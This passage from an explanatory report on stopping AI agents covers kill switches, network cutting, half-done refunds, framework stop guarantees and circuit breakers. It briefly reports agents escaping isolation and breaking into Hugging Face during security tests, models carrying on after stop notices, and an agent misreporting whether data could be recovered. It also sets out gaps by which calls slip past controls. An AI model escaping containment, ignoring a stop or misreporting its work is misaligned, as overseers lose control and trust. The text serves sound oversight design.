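Okta's switch also needs a person to trigger it. Okta says that policy violations and anomalous behaviour don't trigger it, and that automatic triggers are on the roadmap but not in any current release. In the meantime, it tells customers who need a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for responding manually. If somebody takes ten minutes to see the alert and disable the three components, the agent can make another 300 calls before the 1,800 begin. A manual switch is therefore a strong reason to follow the NCSC's suggestion to run early experiments during office hours,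 when more people can watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

CrowdStrike advertises an automatic alternative. Its Continuous Identity for AI Agents grants access when an agent needs it and revokes it when the need ends. CrowdStrike says a companion product continuously inspects prompts and intent for signs of misused permissions or model manipulation, and triggers revocation "before damage is done". The announcement includes a notice that it may discuss unreleased services or features, so a buyer would need to check which parts have shipped. Revocation can come before any damage only if the detector recognises the misuse before the first harmful call and the revocation also covers access the agent already has. A refund for an intact kettle involves no manipulation and is within the agent's permissions, so this kind of detector could easily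 miss it.

### Cutting the network

The NCSC's advice to be able to "pull the plug", as Turner quotes it, extends to the agent's network access and to its link with the infrastructure that runs its model. If the shop blocks the agent's connection to its tools, refunds stop but the model can continue to produce text. If it blocks the connection to the model, the agent cannot choose new actions, although calls the model has already requested may still run. Cutting off the model can also stop helpers that the agent has started on machines staff haven't found, because those helpers need a model too. If they all use the same account with the model's provider, cancelling that account's key stops them from choosing further actions. This fails if the orchestrator can switch to another provider, and it does not stop a plain script, which needs no model.

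How easily an agent can be cut off depends on decisions made long before the emergency, such as how much of the network it can reach. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the four levels of network restriction in the NCSC's advice. At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet. At level 2 it can reach only an approved list of destinations, at level 3 only the service that runs its model, and at level 4 nothing outside its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in), which must then also contain the model.

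How someone stops the agent depends on its level. At level 2, they can empty the list. At level 3, they can cut a single connection. At level 4, there is no outside connection, so they have to stop the model or the agent inside the sandbox, but the agent cannot have reached anyone else's systems through the network. Level 1 is the hardest, because they must block every route at once and may find that the agent has already copied its work or its keys elsewhere. The refund agent has to reach the payment company and the e-mail service, so level 2 is the strictest level that suits it.

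An agent can get past even a strict boundary. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during security tests in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, and a refund agent is very different. Still, the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration to make such escapes less likely.

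### Using the layers together

The fast layers have gaps, and the layers that close those gaps are slow or disruptive. A gateway block takes effect at the next call but misses any call that goes around the gateway. Revoking credentials stops those calls too, but can take up to an hour. If the shop uses both, the gateway rejects the refund agent's calls until its old tokens expire. Of the 1,800 possible calls, only those that avoid the gateway can still get through, and there should be few or none if the network permits no other route.

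If the agent is issuing wrong refunds and the cause is known, staff could block only the refund tool at the gateway. If the whole agent has to stop, they should block its identity at the gateway and end its loops in the orchestrator at about the same time, because a model that receives only refusals may try another way to pay the customer. They can then revoke its credentials within minutes. If calls still arrive after that, something is running outside the orchestrator's loops, and staff should cut the network and kill the processes, even if that interrupts other work.

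If an agent can run code or change other systems, it seems safer to cut the network first and work out the details afterwards, because nobody can be sure what the agent has already started. Administrators need a separate connection so that they can still see whether the cut worked. The logs should be stored outside that network for the same reason.

The layers also need to fail independently. If the orchestrator and the gateway read their flags from the same service, an outage there can disable both switches. If Okta also controls who can log in to the gateway's settings, a fault at Okta could prevent staff from revoking tokens and from blocking calls. The shop should have at least one stop that depends on none of these services. For refunds, that could be the payment company's website, where an employee with a separate login can cancel the key.

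An instruction to the model is still useful once the other layers work. Munirathinam regards the cooperative halt as a graceful first request that also leaves a record of which agent received it and when. The shop could also block every tool and then have the orchestrator ask the model what it had done and what remained unfinished. With its tools blocked, a disobedient model could do no more than write a bad report. Staff should check the report against the payment company's records, since Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could get his data back.

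## What happens to a task that is half done when the agent is stopped?

Any of these stops can interrupt a refund halfway. Suppose staff stop the shop's agent after the payment company has paid a customer $60 for her broken kettle but before the agent e-mails her. She has the money but no explanation, and the shop's task list still shows her refund as open. An employee who then works through the open refunds by hand may pay her another $60.

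Her refund is an *in-flight task*, one that had started but not finished when staff ordered the stop. The shop would have few enough of these for staff to sort out by hand. If its 10,000 daily conversations arrive evenly and last six minutes each, about 42 are open at any moment, and fewer than two of those concern refunds. A firm whose agents spend days on each task may have thousands open, so it needs to decide in advance what a stop should do with them.

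### Abort, finish or pause

The operator can abort the task at once, let the current step finish, let the whole task finish, or pause it with its progress saved. Machine builders face a similar choice, and IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. According to *Stop Categories*, a summary by the robot maker Universal Robots, a category 0 stop removes the power immediately, a category 1 stop halts the robot in a controlled way and then removes the power, and a category 2 stop halts the robot but leaves the power on.

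| Option | Nearest category | The half-done kettle refund | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort at once | 0 | The money may have moved without any record of it | A second payment, or a customer who never hears from the shop |
| Finish the current step | 1 | Payment confirmed and recorded, e-mail unsent | The current step may be the harmful one |
| Pause with progress saved | 2 | As above, but the agent can carry on later | The tools still work, so a faulty pause lets actions through |
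| Finish the whole task | None | Payment and e-mail both complete | Every remaining step may do harm |

A Category 0 stop isn't necessarily the safest, because a machine without power can keep moving for a while. The equipment maker Schneider Electric warns customers about hazards while a machine coasts to a standstill. Similarly, an action that an agent has started can continue after the agent is killed. If the orchestrator dies while waiting for the payment company's reply, the company will probably still pay the refund, but the shop will lose the confirmation. Aborting then doesn't save the $60 and leaves staff unsure where the money is.

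For most refunds, a category 1 stop is therefore better. The orchestrator blocks new tool calls, waits perhaps ten seconds for the reply to the outstanding one, saves the reply and ends the process. This works only if the steps are short. If a single tool call e-mails 50,000 customers, waiting for it to finish means they all get the e-mail, so staff have to abort it. If the tool sends batches of 100 and the orchestrator can stop between batches, at most 100 more e-mails go out.

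wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from an industrial supplier, allows categories 0 and 1 in dangerous situations but not category 2, which it reserves for changes of operating mode. The rule seems right for agents as well. A paused agent whose tools still work is only as safe as the pause. If staff suspect harm, they can save the task's progress as they would for a pause and disconnect the tools anyway.

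None of the three categories corresponds to finishing the whole task, which software teams call draining and use before planned maintenance. The shop could also drain its refund tasks in an emergency if the fault were in something those tasks never use, such as a new tool for changing delivery slots.

### When standing still does harm

All three categories end with the machine at rest, which is usually best for a factory robot but was bad for Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including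 the one at the substation.

Nobody had ordered Waymo's cars to stop there. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, Waymo said that its cars had got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers. Remote confirmation is a sensible fallback for a single car, but it failed when much of the fleet needed it at once.

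Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city-wide gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. That may explain the gridlock as a whole, but not why people had to fetch 63 cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too, so some cars may have lost contact altogether. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it had per car or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't tell how far short its staffing fell.

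During the blackout, Waymo switched to a better kind of stop, directing its cars to "pull over and park appropriately" and bringing them back to its depots in waves, according to the company (quoted in Smart Cities Dive, 2025). A parked car can wait for hours without holding up an ambulance. Stanford CIS observes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so the order of recovery can also matter.

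Stopping a software agent partway through a task can leave a system unusable. Suppose an agent is updating a shop's website, and staff stop it after it has taken the old version offline but before it has started the new one. The website would stay offline until somebody finished the job. Stopping many tasks at once could also create a queue for human help. If every stopped task has to wait for an employee, a stop that affects thousands of tasks needs far more employees than are usually on duty.

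### Designing a safe state

A stopped task is in a *safe state* if it can wait without further harm until someone deals with it. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase in its rules on human oversight. What counts as safe changes as the task proceeds. Before the agent sends the refund request, the task can safely wait. Once the payment company has the request, the task is safe only if someone can later find out whether the money moved.

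In the code of every tool that has side effects, the shop should therefore mark the point after which the tool can't withdraw the action, and save a record on each side of it:

```
key = "refund:" + order + ":" + item
save(task, "about to refund", key, amount)
reply = payment_company.refund(order, amount, key)
save(task, "refunded", key, reply)
```

A stop before the first `save` leaves nothing to clean up, and a stop after the second leaves only the e-mail to send. If the agent is stopped between the two, the record reads "about to refund" and the money may or may not have moved. An employee who sees that record knows to check with the payment company before doing anything else, whereas without it the task would look as if the agent had never tried to pay.

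The `key` makes it safe to repeat the request. It is an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same each time the software attempts the same action. A payment company that supports such keys recognises the second request as a repeat and doesn't pay again. If the refund was justified, the shop can therefore resend the request with the old key, and the customer receives a single $60 refund whether or not the first attempt got through.

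Khan describes three ways to make the key. The shop can name it after the action (as in the code above), compute it from the arguments of the tool call, or use the identifier the framework gave the call. The framework's identifier is risky because a framework may issue a new one when it repeats a call, and the payment company would then treat the repeat as a new refund. A key computed from the arguments works as long as the software repeats a stored call. But if the model runs again and gives the reason as "damaged" instead of "broken", the arguments change and so does the key.

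A key can also be too broad. If it contained only the order number, a customer who returned a kettle and a toaster from the same order would get only one refund, because the payment company would treat the other as a repeat. The customer would at least complain, whereas a double payment may go unnoticed for months.

Some actions take effect in more than one phase. A shop may reserve an amount on a customer's card and collect it later. As Khan points out, refusing the collection leaves the reservation in place, so a stop between the two phases would tie up the customer's money until the reservation expired or someone released it. Each phase therefore needs its own key and its own safe state.

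The agent may also have locked the order record so that nobody else could change it during the refund. If the lock stays in place after the agent stops, staff can't repair the order. Releasing every lock immediately would also be a mistake, because a colleague could pay the refund again before anyone knows whether the first attempt worked. The stop routine should release the lock once the record is marked "refunded", and otherwise transfer the lock to the employee who takes over. The routine needs its own credentials, since staff may have just revoked the agent's.

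The task should go to a named employee, because everyone can easily leave a task in a shared inbox to someone else. The handover can be a short list of what the customer asked for, which steps the payment company has confirmed, which step has an unknown outcome, and what remains to be done. The orchestrator should fill it in from the saved records, not from the model's account.

### Undoing the finished steps

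Sometimes the best safe state is the one the task started from. The standard method for returning to it comes from databases. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed long transactions that delayed shorter ones by holding on to the database's resources. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database system guarantees that either all the short transactions complete or *compensating transactions* run to amend what the finished ones did.

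Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga*, a page on software design, adds a reason that fits the shop better. When a transaction involves several organisations' systems, a lock shared by all of them is expensive and may be impossible if the network fails. The payment company will not freeze its accounts until the shop's e-mail has gone out. Suppose that instead of refunding the kettle, the agent exchanges it for a model that costs $10 more:

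```
step 1  reserve the new kettle        undo 1  release the reservation
step 2  charge the $10 difference     undo 2  refund the $10
step 3  book a courier                undo 3  cancel the courier

no stop:                  step 1, step 2, step 3
stop after step 2:        step 1, step 2, undo 2, undo 1
```

The undo steps don't restore the original situation exactly. The customer will see a charge and a refund on her statement, and another customer may have found the kettle sold out while it was reserved. Other actions are even harder to undo. The shop can't unsend an e-mail, only send a correction, and it may need the customer's consent to take back a refund she has already received. It makes sense to put such steps last, so that a stop is more likely to come before them.

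A stop should trigger the undo steps automatically only in some cases. It clearly shouldn't for the original kettle refund, because the customer was owed the money and lacks only an e-mail, so somebody should finish that task. In the exchange, other customers can't buy the reserved kettle while the task is stopped, and releasing it harms nobody except perhaps the customer who wanted the exchange. The stop routine could therefore undo the exchange steps after, say, an hour without a decision from staff.

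Automatic undoing also depends on trustworthy records. If the order look-up has been returning other customers' data, the undo steps may use the same wrong data and charge or refund the wrong people. When staff don't know what caused the fault, they should leave the finished steps alone until someone has checked them. The undo steps should be ordinary code that a programmer wrote and tested, because a faulty agent can't be relied on to repair its own work.

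Undo steps are side effects too, and they happen after the stop. A gateway that blocks everything from the refund agent would also block its undo steps, unless they run under a separate identity. Staff also need to know that these steps run after a stop. Otherwise, if they see payments continue after using the switch, they may reasonably conclude that it failed and cut the network in the middle of the clean-up.

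### How agent frameworks handle a stop

So far, the stop itself has been assumed to work as ordered. Khan's preprint of July 2026 tested this for the software frameworks on which many companies build their agents. It sets out four things that a stop should guarantee:

1. While the agent is waiting for a person's approval, none of its actions that the approval is meant to control takes place.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes place.
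3. When a paused agent resumes, each action takes place at most once.
4. Once the software has reported a cancellation or a timeout, no further action of that run takes effect.

Khan wrote a small test program for each guarantee and decided in advance what would count as a failure. The programs contained no language model, and each "action" only added a line to a log, so the results depend on the framework alone. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

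| Framework | A parallel action runs during an approval pause | An action repeats on resume | An action lands after cancellation | An action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on its own thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on its own thread | No |
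| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on its own thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on its own thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes, if the tool runs on its own thread | The action lands first, and the timeout error follows |

The parallel action is the most serious of the four faults. Suppose refunds above $50 need a supervisor's approval, and the model requests both a refund and an e-mail telling the customer that her money is on its way in a single output. The framework holds the refund but sends the e-mail, so if the supervisor then rejects the refund, the customer has already been promised it. A faster supervisor wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver the decision. In one demonstration, a real web request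 reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

To see which actions still run while a workflow is paused for approval, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval and one to three actions. LangGraph works in steps and runs everything that is ready in a step together. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval ran during the pause. The other 694 did not; 363 of them came after the approval on the same branch, and 331 belonged to later steps elsewhere. This suggests that, at least in LangGraph, putting each consequential action behind its own approval is a simple precaution. If the shop's e-mail can go out only after the supervisor has approved the refund, it can't be sent while that approval is pending.

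Repeated actions cost money more directly. Suppose one piece of the shop's LangGraph code pays the $60 refund and then asks for approval to add a $15 voucher. When the supervisor approves, LangGraph runs that piece again from the start and pays a second $60. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, but a programmer who hasn't read it is unlikely to expect it. An idempotency key at the payment company would prevent the second payment, and so would moving the refund into a separate piece of code. In the 1,000 workflows, which kept actions and approvals separate, no completed action ran twice.

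Whether a cancelled action still takes effect depends on details of the code that the staff operating the switch can't see. Python can interrupt a tool written as asynchronous code at the points where it waits, but not one that runs on its own thread. JavaScript can't reliably interrupt either kind. The refund tool could pass a test one month and fail it the next because a programmer had rewritten it. This fault does less damage than the others because it usually affects only the action under way. Timeouts have a similar problem, but a framework can avoid it. OpenAI's toolkit, for example, doesn't allow its built-in time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt.

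### How often it happens

A framework can leak only if the model requests the calls together, so Khan also ran live models on three tasks that tend to prompt such requests. In LangGraph, the consequential action ran during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Each model had 300 runs, and the action leaked in 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. It leaked every time a model requested the calls together.

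The 18% average is weak evidence about ordinary use, because Khan wrote the tasks and picked the ones most likely to trigger the fault. The tests also put the approval and the consequential action on separate branches, so they don't show that an action placed directly after an approval can bypass it.

The condition was rare on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an existing benchmark. GPT-4o and Claude tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time. In the 71 outputs that requested a consequential action, neither model also requested a harmless look-up. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in nine of its 52 such outputs, while Claude never did.

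The task seems to matter at least as much as the model. GPT-4o requested both actions at once in all 500 runs on five tasks that each called for two consequential actions, such as deploying code and announcing it. Khan expects the same when an agent has to refund and message a customer, though none of the five tasks tested that. A shop whose agent has worked well for months could presumably encounter the fault after changing its model or adding a tool.

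Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug reports and found 13 that directly describe such failures. Six concern work repeated when a task resumes, five concern several approvals pending at once, and two concern cancellation. No user reported that an action had gone ahead while someone was deciding whether to allow it. Users could easily miss such an incident, but for now there is better evidence from real use of repeated work and failed cancellations than of this fault.

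### What Temporal fixes

Programmers often recommend a *durable-execution engine* for problems like these. This is software that stores the result of every completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a well-known engine of this kind, and it fixed the repeats. When Khan shut down the program during an approval wait and forced a new copy to rebuild everything from the stored history, the new copy read the result of the completed action instead of performing the action again.

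The other faults remained. A parallel action still ran while the workflow was waiting for approval, so a later rejection came too late to prevent it. An action could also take effect after a timeout. Cancellation worked for a tool that sent Temporal regular signals, called heartbeats, because Temporal delivers the cancellation through them. Without heartbeats, the same tool completed its action after the cancellation. Temporal's documentation explains the need for heartbeats and never implies that waiting on one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count these results as failures to do what Temporal promises. The shop could fix cancellation by adding heartbeats to its tools, but it would still need another way to hold back parallel actions.

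### A gateway that remembers

Khan's remedy is a gateway called SoundGate, which runs as a separate program outside the framework. Before a tool acts, it submits the identifier of its run and the action's key, and it proceeds only if the gateway answers "release". The rules fit in a few lines:

```
if the run is cancelled:                 refuse
if this run has released this key:       refuse as a repeat
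if a person has rejected it:             refuse
if it needs approval:                    hold it until a person decides
otherwise:                               remember the key and release
```

The framework still starts the parallel e-mail during the pause, but the gateway holds it if the shop has marked that e-mail as needing approval. The first rule applies to a refund from a cancelled run, and the second applies to a second $60 refund. When every action was routed through SoundGate, none leaked in the same 1,200 live runs. In 20 τ-bench episodes, the gateway also released all 20 legitimate changes that the agent tried to make, adding about a millisecond to each.

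SoundGate detects repeats only within a run. If the customer writes again the next day, the agent starts a new run, and the gateway would release another refund with the same key. The payment company's own key check would catch the repeat if the company stores keys for long enough, so the shop should use both checks.

Like any gateway, SoundGate works only if every action passes through it. Connecting a tool took Khan 22 lines of Python, but in a real company most of the effort would go into finding all the tools. If a programmer forgets to connect one, it acts without any check and nobody notices. If the network lets the agent's tools reach only the gateway, the forgotten tool fails with an error instead, which interrupts the service but reveals the mistake. Tools that act by writing to shared files need separate restrictions because network rules don't affect them.

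If the gateway goes down, tools must refuse to act, so the refund service goes down too. A held action waits indefinitely if no supervisor is available, unless the shop adds a timer that rejects it after a set period. SoundGate can't recall a payment it has released or undo the first half of a two-phase payment, so the shop would still need its undo steps.

These results come from a single-author preprint in which Khan evaluated a remedy he had built. His checks exposed two bugs in the gateway during development, one of which could have released the same held action twice. The findings about the frameworks seem the most solid, since the tests are small, give the same result each time and can be repeated without a model. But they describe particular versions from mid-2026, and the frameworks' maintainers have already fixed some related bugs. They also cover only software that Khan could run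 on his own machines, which excludes the closed agent platforms that many companies rent.

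## When should an agent be stopped automatically for acting or spending too fast?

Khan's gateway blocks a second payment of the same refund in one run. It would still release 1,000 wrong refunds in an hour if each went to a different customer and none needed approval. Each refund would look normal on its own, but a circuit breaker can catch them because it counts them together.

### The classic circuit breaker

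Programmers first used circuit breakers to keep a failing server from making the programs that call it fail too. Those programs may wait a long time for each reply, and if hundreds of calls are waiting at once, the calling program can run out of memory or connections. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularising the technique. The program makes each call through a small piece of code that counts failures. After a set number of failures, that code stops making the calls and returns an error immediately.

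As in an electrical breaker, "closed" means that calls go through and "open" means that they don't. This is easy to confuse with "fail open", which means letting everything through. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states:

1. **Closed.** Calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. The count restarts at regular intervals, so that occasional failures don't add up over days. If it passes the threshold within one interval, known as the window, the breaker opens and starts a timer.
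2. **Open.** Every call fails at once without reaching the server.
3. **Half-open.** When the timer ends, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes. If any of them fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

By default, one of Microsoft's programming libraries uses a 30-second window, ignores any window with fewer than 100 calls, and waits five seconds before a trial call.

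The classic breaker protects a caller from a failing service, but the shop has to protect its money and its customers from the agent making the calls. The payment company's service may be working perfectly and return a success for every wrong refund. In *Circuit Breaker*'s sample code, a success resets the failure count to zero, so an agent could pay a wrong refund every second all day without tripping the breaker. Microsoft's default minimum wouldn't suit the shop either, because one refund a second is only 30 in a window. A breaker for an agent has to count successful actions, and it usually has to trip after far fewer of them.

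### What to measure

The simplest quantity to measure is the number of actions per minute, counted separately for each tool. The shop's agent makes about 30 tool calls a minute but issues only about 17 refunds an hour. If it issued 20 extra refunds in one minute, total calls would rise from 30 to 50, which could be mistaken for a busy minute, but refunds would be at about 70 times their normal rate.

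A limit on the amount of money moved can catch a fault that a limit on the number of actions misses, such as a single $6,000 refund for a $60 kettle. The breaker has to add the requested amount to the total before deciding whether to allow the payment; otherwise it trips only after the $6,000 has gone.

Spending on the model needs its own limits, because an agent can run up a large bill without changing any outside system. A limit per run catches a single expensive run, but a bug that starts a ten-cent run every second costs $360 an hour, so an hourly limit is needed too. tianpan.co's *Agent Circuit Breakers*, a practitioner's essay, recommends watching how fast an agent spends as well as the total. If an agent's normal request costs ten cents, spending $5 a minute is a warning sign even when the run is still within its budget.

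Repeated calls are a sign that the agent is stuck. The essay suggests keeping a short list of recent calls and reacting when, for example, five of the last seven are the same. The program should first put the arguments into a standard form, because a model may add a space or reorder the fields, making identical calls look different. It should also compare the results, because an agent that checks every minute whether a parcel has arrived has a good reason to repeat the call, and the result eventually changes. Two calls that keep undoing each other are also a loop, even though neither immediately repeats the one before it.

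The essay proposes sending the model a message pointing out the repetition when it is first detected, and ending the run only if the repetition continues. That seems reasonable for look-ups, where another repeat does little harm. It would be a poor rule for refunds, because the models in Munirathinam's tests often carried on after a notice to stop.

An agent can also fail to make progress even when it isn't repeating itself. tianpan.co proposes that every few steps the agent report what it has achieved, what it will do next and how many steps remain. If it names the same next goal three times in a row, the program stops it. This check is weak because it relies on the model's own report. Where possible, the operator should use a measure that doesn't depend on that report, such as the number of conversations closed or software tests passed.

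### Budgets, rate limits and breakers

Operators can apply three different controls to any of these quantities. A budget is a fixed total for a run or a day. A rate limit sets how much may happen in a period, refuses the excess and then allows more. A breaker stops everything it covers and stays open until something resets it. The differences are large if a refund agent starts paying $80 every second:

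| Control | Effect on the runaway | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of $5,000 per run | Ends the run after 62 refunds, in about a minute | The next run, which starts with a fresh $5,000 |
| Rate limit of 25 refunds per five minutes | Slows it to 300 refunds, or $24,000, an hour until somebody notices | Any fault slower than the limit |
| Breaker that trips at 25 refunds in five minutes | Stops it after about 25 seconds and $2,000 | Any fault that stays below 25 |

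Three Dots Labs' *Circuit Breaker*, from a programming course, describes rate limits as preventive and breakers as reactive. Of the three, only the breaker treats the excess as evidence of a fault. It is also the most disruptive when it trips by mistake, because it blocks good refunds along with bad ones.

Teams may also raise a step limit each time an agent reaches it, which tianpan.co compares to replacing a blown household fuse with a bigger one. If a difficult but legitimate task runs out of steps at 50 and the team raises the limit to 100, the next runaway agent can take twice as many steps. That may more than double the cost, since later steps often send the model a longer conversation.

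### Setting the threshold

Suppose a retailer with about seven times the shop's traffic issues ten refunds every five minutes on average, and its breaker trips on the 25th. If customers ask for refunds independently and at a steady average rate, the number in each window follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. It gives the chance that an ordinary window reaches 25:

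```
chance of 25 or more, if the average is 10  ≈ 0.000047  (about 0.005%)
five-minute windows in a year = 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120
false trips a year            ≈ 105,120 × 0.000047 ≈ 5
```

This assumes separate windows, such as 12:00 to 12:05 and 12:05 to 12:10. These can miss a burst that crosses the boundary, such as 20 refunds just before 12:05 and 20 just after. A sliding window, which always covers the latest five minutes, catches such a burst, but it also has more chances to reach 25 by accident. A standard approximation gives roughly 45 false trips a year, or nearly one a week.

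A runaway agent that pays 60 refunds a minute reaches the breaker's limit of 25 in about 25 seconds. At $80 each, those refunds cost the retailer about $2,000. With a sliding window, the retailer loses less because the window usually already contains about ten ordinary refunds, so the breaker trips after about 15 seconds. If a person had to stop the agent and took ten minutes to notice the problem, the retailer would lose $48,000.

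Raising the threshold to 30 would let through five more wrong refunds, worth $400, each time the agent ran away, but it would cut false trips with a sliding window from about 45 a year to about one every three years. That looks like a very good trade, because either setting would catch a runaway this fast within seconds.

Real refunds are less regular than in the model. If the average doubles to 20 on a busy evening, about 16% of ordinary windows reach 25, causing about two false trips an hour. At four in the morning, when the average might be two, a threshold of 25 is higher than necessary. The threshold should vary with the time of day, and staff should raise it before a burst they know about, such as a product recall. A sensible way to choose the threshold is to run the breaker for a few weeks in a mode that only records when it would have tripped.

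### Faults that stay below the threshold

Slow, steady errors can cost more than a sudden burst of spending. If the retailer's agent pays one wrong refund every five minutes, the average rises only from 10 refunds per five minutes to 11, but the retailer loses about $23,000 a day. A limit on the daily total might help, although ordinary variation between weekdays could easily hide 288 refunds on top of the usual 2,880. Checking a sample would work better. About 9% of that day's refunds would be wrong, so an employee who checked 50 at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong refund.

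A single threshold also works poorly when several agents share the work. Suppose the retailer runs 20 copies of the agent, each with its own counter. Each copy could pay 24 refunds in five minutes without being stopped, for a total of 480 refunds worth $38,400. A shared counter prevents this, but then one faulty copy stops refunds from all 20. The retailer could use both kinds of counter, with a low threshold that stops one copy and a higher one that stops them all.

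Even a shared counter can fail when requests arrive together. If 50 agents read the count at the same moment, each may find that only ten refunds have gone out, and all 50 then pay. InfoQ (2026) raises this concern about rules over sequences of actions, which can look correct for one request at a time and fail when several run at once. The breaker has to record the new refund and read the count in one indivisible step, before payment:

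```
if the breaker is open:              refuse
add this refund to the shared count and read the total   (one step)
if the total for the last 5 minutes is 30 or more:
    open the breaker, alert staff and refuse
otherwise:                           pay
```

### Amazon's limits

Amazon Web Services (AWS) added two relevant features to its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, in August 2026. Both work at the platform's gateway.

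The first is rate limiting. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, an operator can group traffic by caller, by tool or by the service behind the gateway, and set a rate for each group. A rate of zero blocks the group, so it can serve as a kill switch. Changes take up to 30 seconds to apply. By default, the gateway lets requests through if the rate-limiting service is down or if it can't match a request to a group. AWS warns operators not to rely on rate limits alone for security.

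AWS's *Rate limit metrics* lists limits on requests, model tokens (the pieces of text providers usually charge for) and open connections. AWS's launch post, *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, explains that one measure isn't enough because a loop of retries produces many requests, a task with heavy reasoning uses many tokens, and a long research session may hold a connection open with little traffic.

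A low rate limit can still let through a burst of requests. In *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*, Kamino (2026) set a limit of two requests a minute, then sent requests in quick succession after a quiet period. Fourteen got through because unused allowance had built up. If each had been an $80 refund, they would have cost $1,120 before the limit took effect.

The second feature lets rules depend on what the agent has already done. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that such a rule can look back up to 24 hours within a session, and AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples. One rule forbids a fourth transfer of funds within five minutes. Another forbids a transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000, so it would block the third transfer of 1,000 in that period. A third rule requires a one-minute wait after each completed transfer. Another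 permits a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up earlier, which could stop a wrong payment even when the agent is making transfers at a normal rate.

These examples act like rate limits, since transfers resume as earlier ones drop out of the window. The cap of 3,000 per five minutes would still allow almost 36,000 an hour. More seriously, each count covers only one session. The caller chooses the session's identifier, and AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. This can happen without anyone trying to evade the rule. If a customer-service agent uses a separate session for each conversation, it could issue 1,000 wrong refunds to 1,000 customers without any count rising above one.

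The rate limits can cover all sessions, but their longest window is a minute, so neither feature provides the retailer's breaker, which needs a shared count over five minutes. The retailer could keep that count itself and have its program set the refund tool's rate to zero when the count reaches 25. The change can take 30 seconds, so a runaway agent might pay 30 more refunds, bringing the loss to about $4,400.

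Adding or updating a sequence rule invalidates the active sessions, and the replacement sessions start with an empty history. Tightening a limit during an incident to contain a runaway agent would therefore clear the counts, so it is better to block the tool first. AWS offers a log-only mode in which operators can test a rule before enforcing it. InfoQ reports that rules with memory can take longer to evaluate as the record of events grows, and that AWS's tools for formally analysing simpler rules don't work on them.

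### GitHub's limits

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a service in public preview, runs coding agents on software projects hosted on GitHub, either at set times or in response to events such as a new bug report. GitHub's draft *AI Credits Specification* (2026) converts the cost of each model call into credits worth one cent each. By default, a run may use 1,000 credits ($10), and a workflow may use 5,000 ($50) in any 24 hours. Setting either cap to -1 turns it off.

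GitHub's *Cost Management* describes a daily cap that is checked at the start of each run. If the last 24 hours have already used up the allowance, the check skips the agent and opens an issue (a report on the project's page). A run that starts when spending is just below the $50 cap can still use its own $10 limit, so the real daily maximum is nearer $60.

It can also be much higher, because GitHub skips the daily check in several cases, including runs that a person starts by hand or with a comment command, since blocking them would frustrate a deliberate request. GitHub also skips the check when another workflow or an outside program starts the run, and leaves the initiating workflow to enforce its own budget. That seems risky, because the caller may be what is malfunctioning. A faulty script that triggered 50 runs in a day could spend up to $500 even with both default caps in place.

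A budget for an individual user may not limit an agent's spending. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) explains that these budgets don't apply when the organisation pays for the run. GitHub also cautions that its credit figures are estimates and may differ from the provider's invoice.

GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes limits on things other than spending. A run can last 20 minutes by default and can assign work to only one other agent. If each agent could assign work to three others, the fifth round of assignments alone would add 243 agents. A ten-second delay between assignments can't be turned off, and actions by the service's own account don't trigger further workflows, which prevents a common kind of endless loop. An optional limit on how often each user can start a workflow exempts everyone with write access by default, so it wouldn't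 stop a compromised or badly automated account with that access.

GitHub suggests estimating a cap for an existing workflow from the highest-cost recent run, and its sample command retrieves five runs. Five is too few for a hard limit. If the workflow doesn't change, the next run has about a one-in-six chance of costing more than all five, so the cap would interrupt many healthy runs.

### Spending caps that act late

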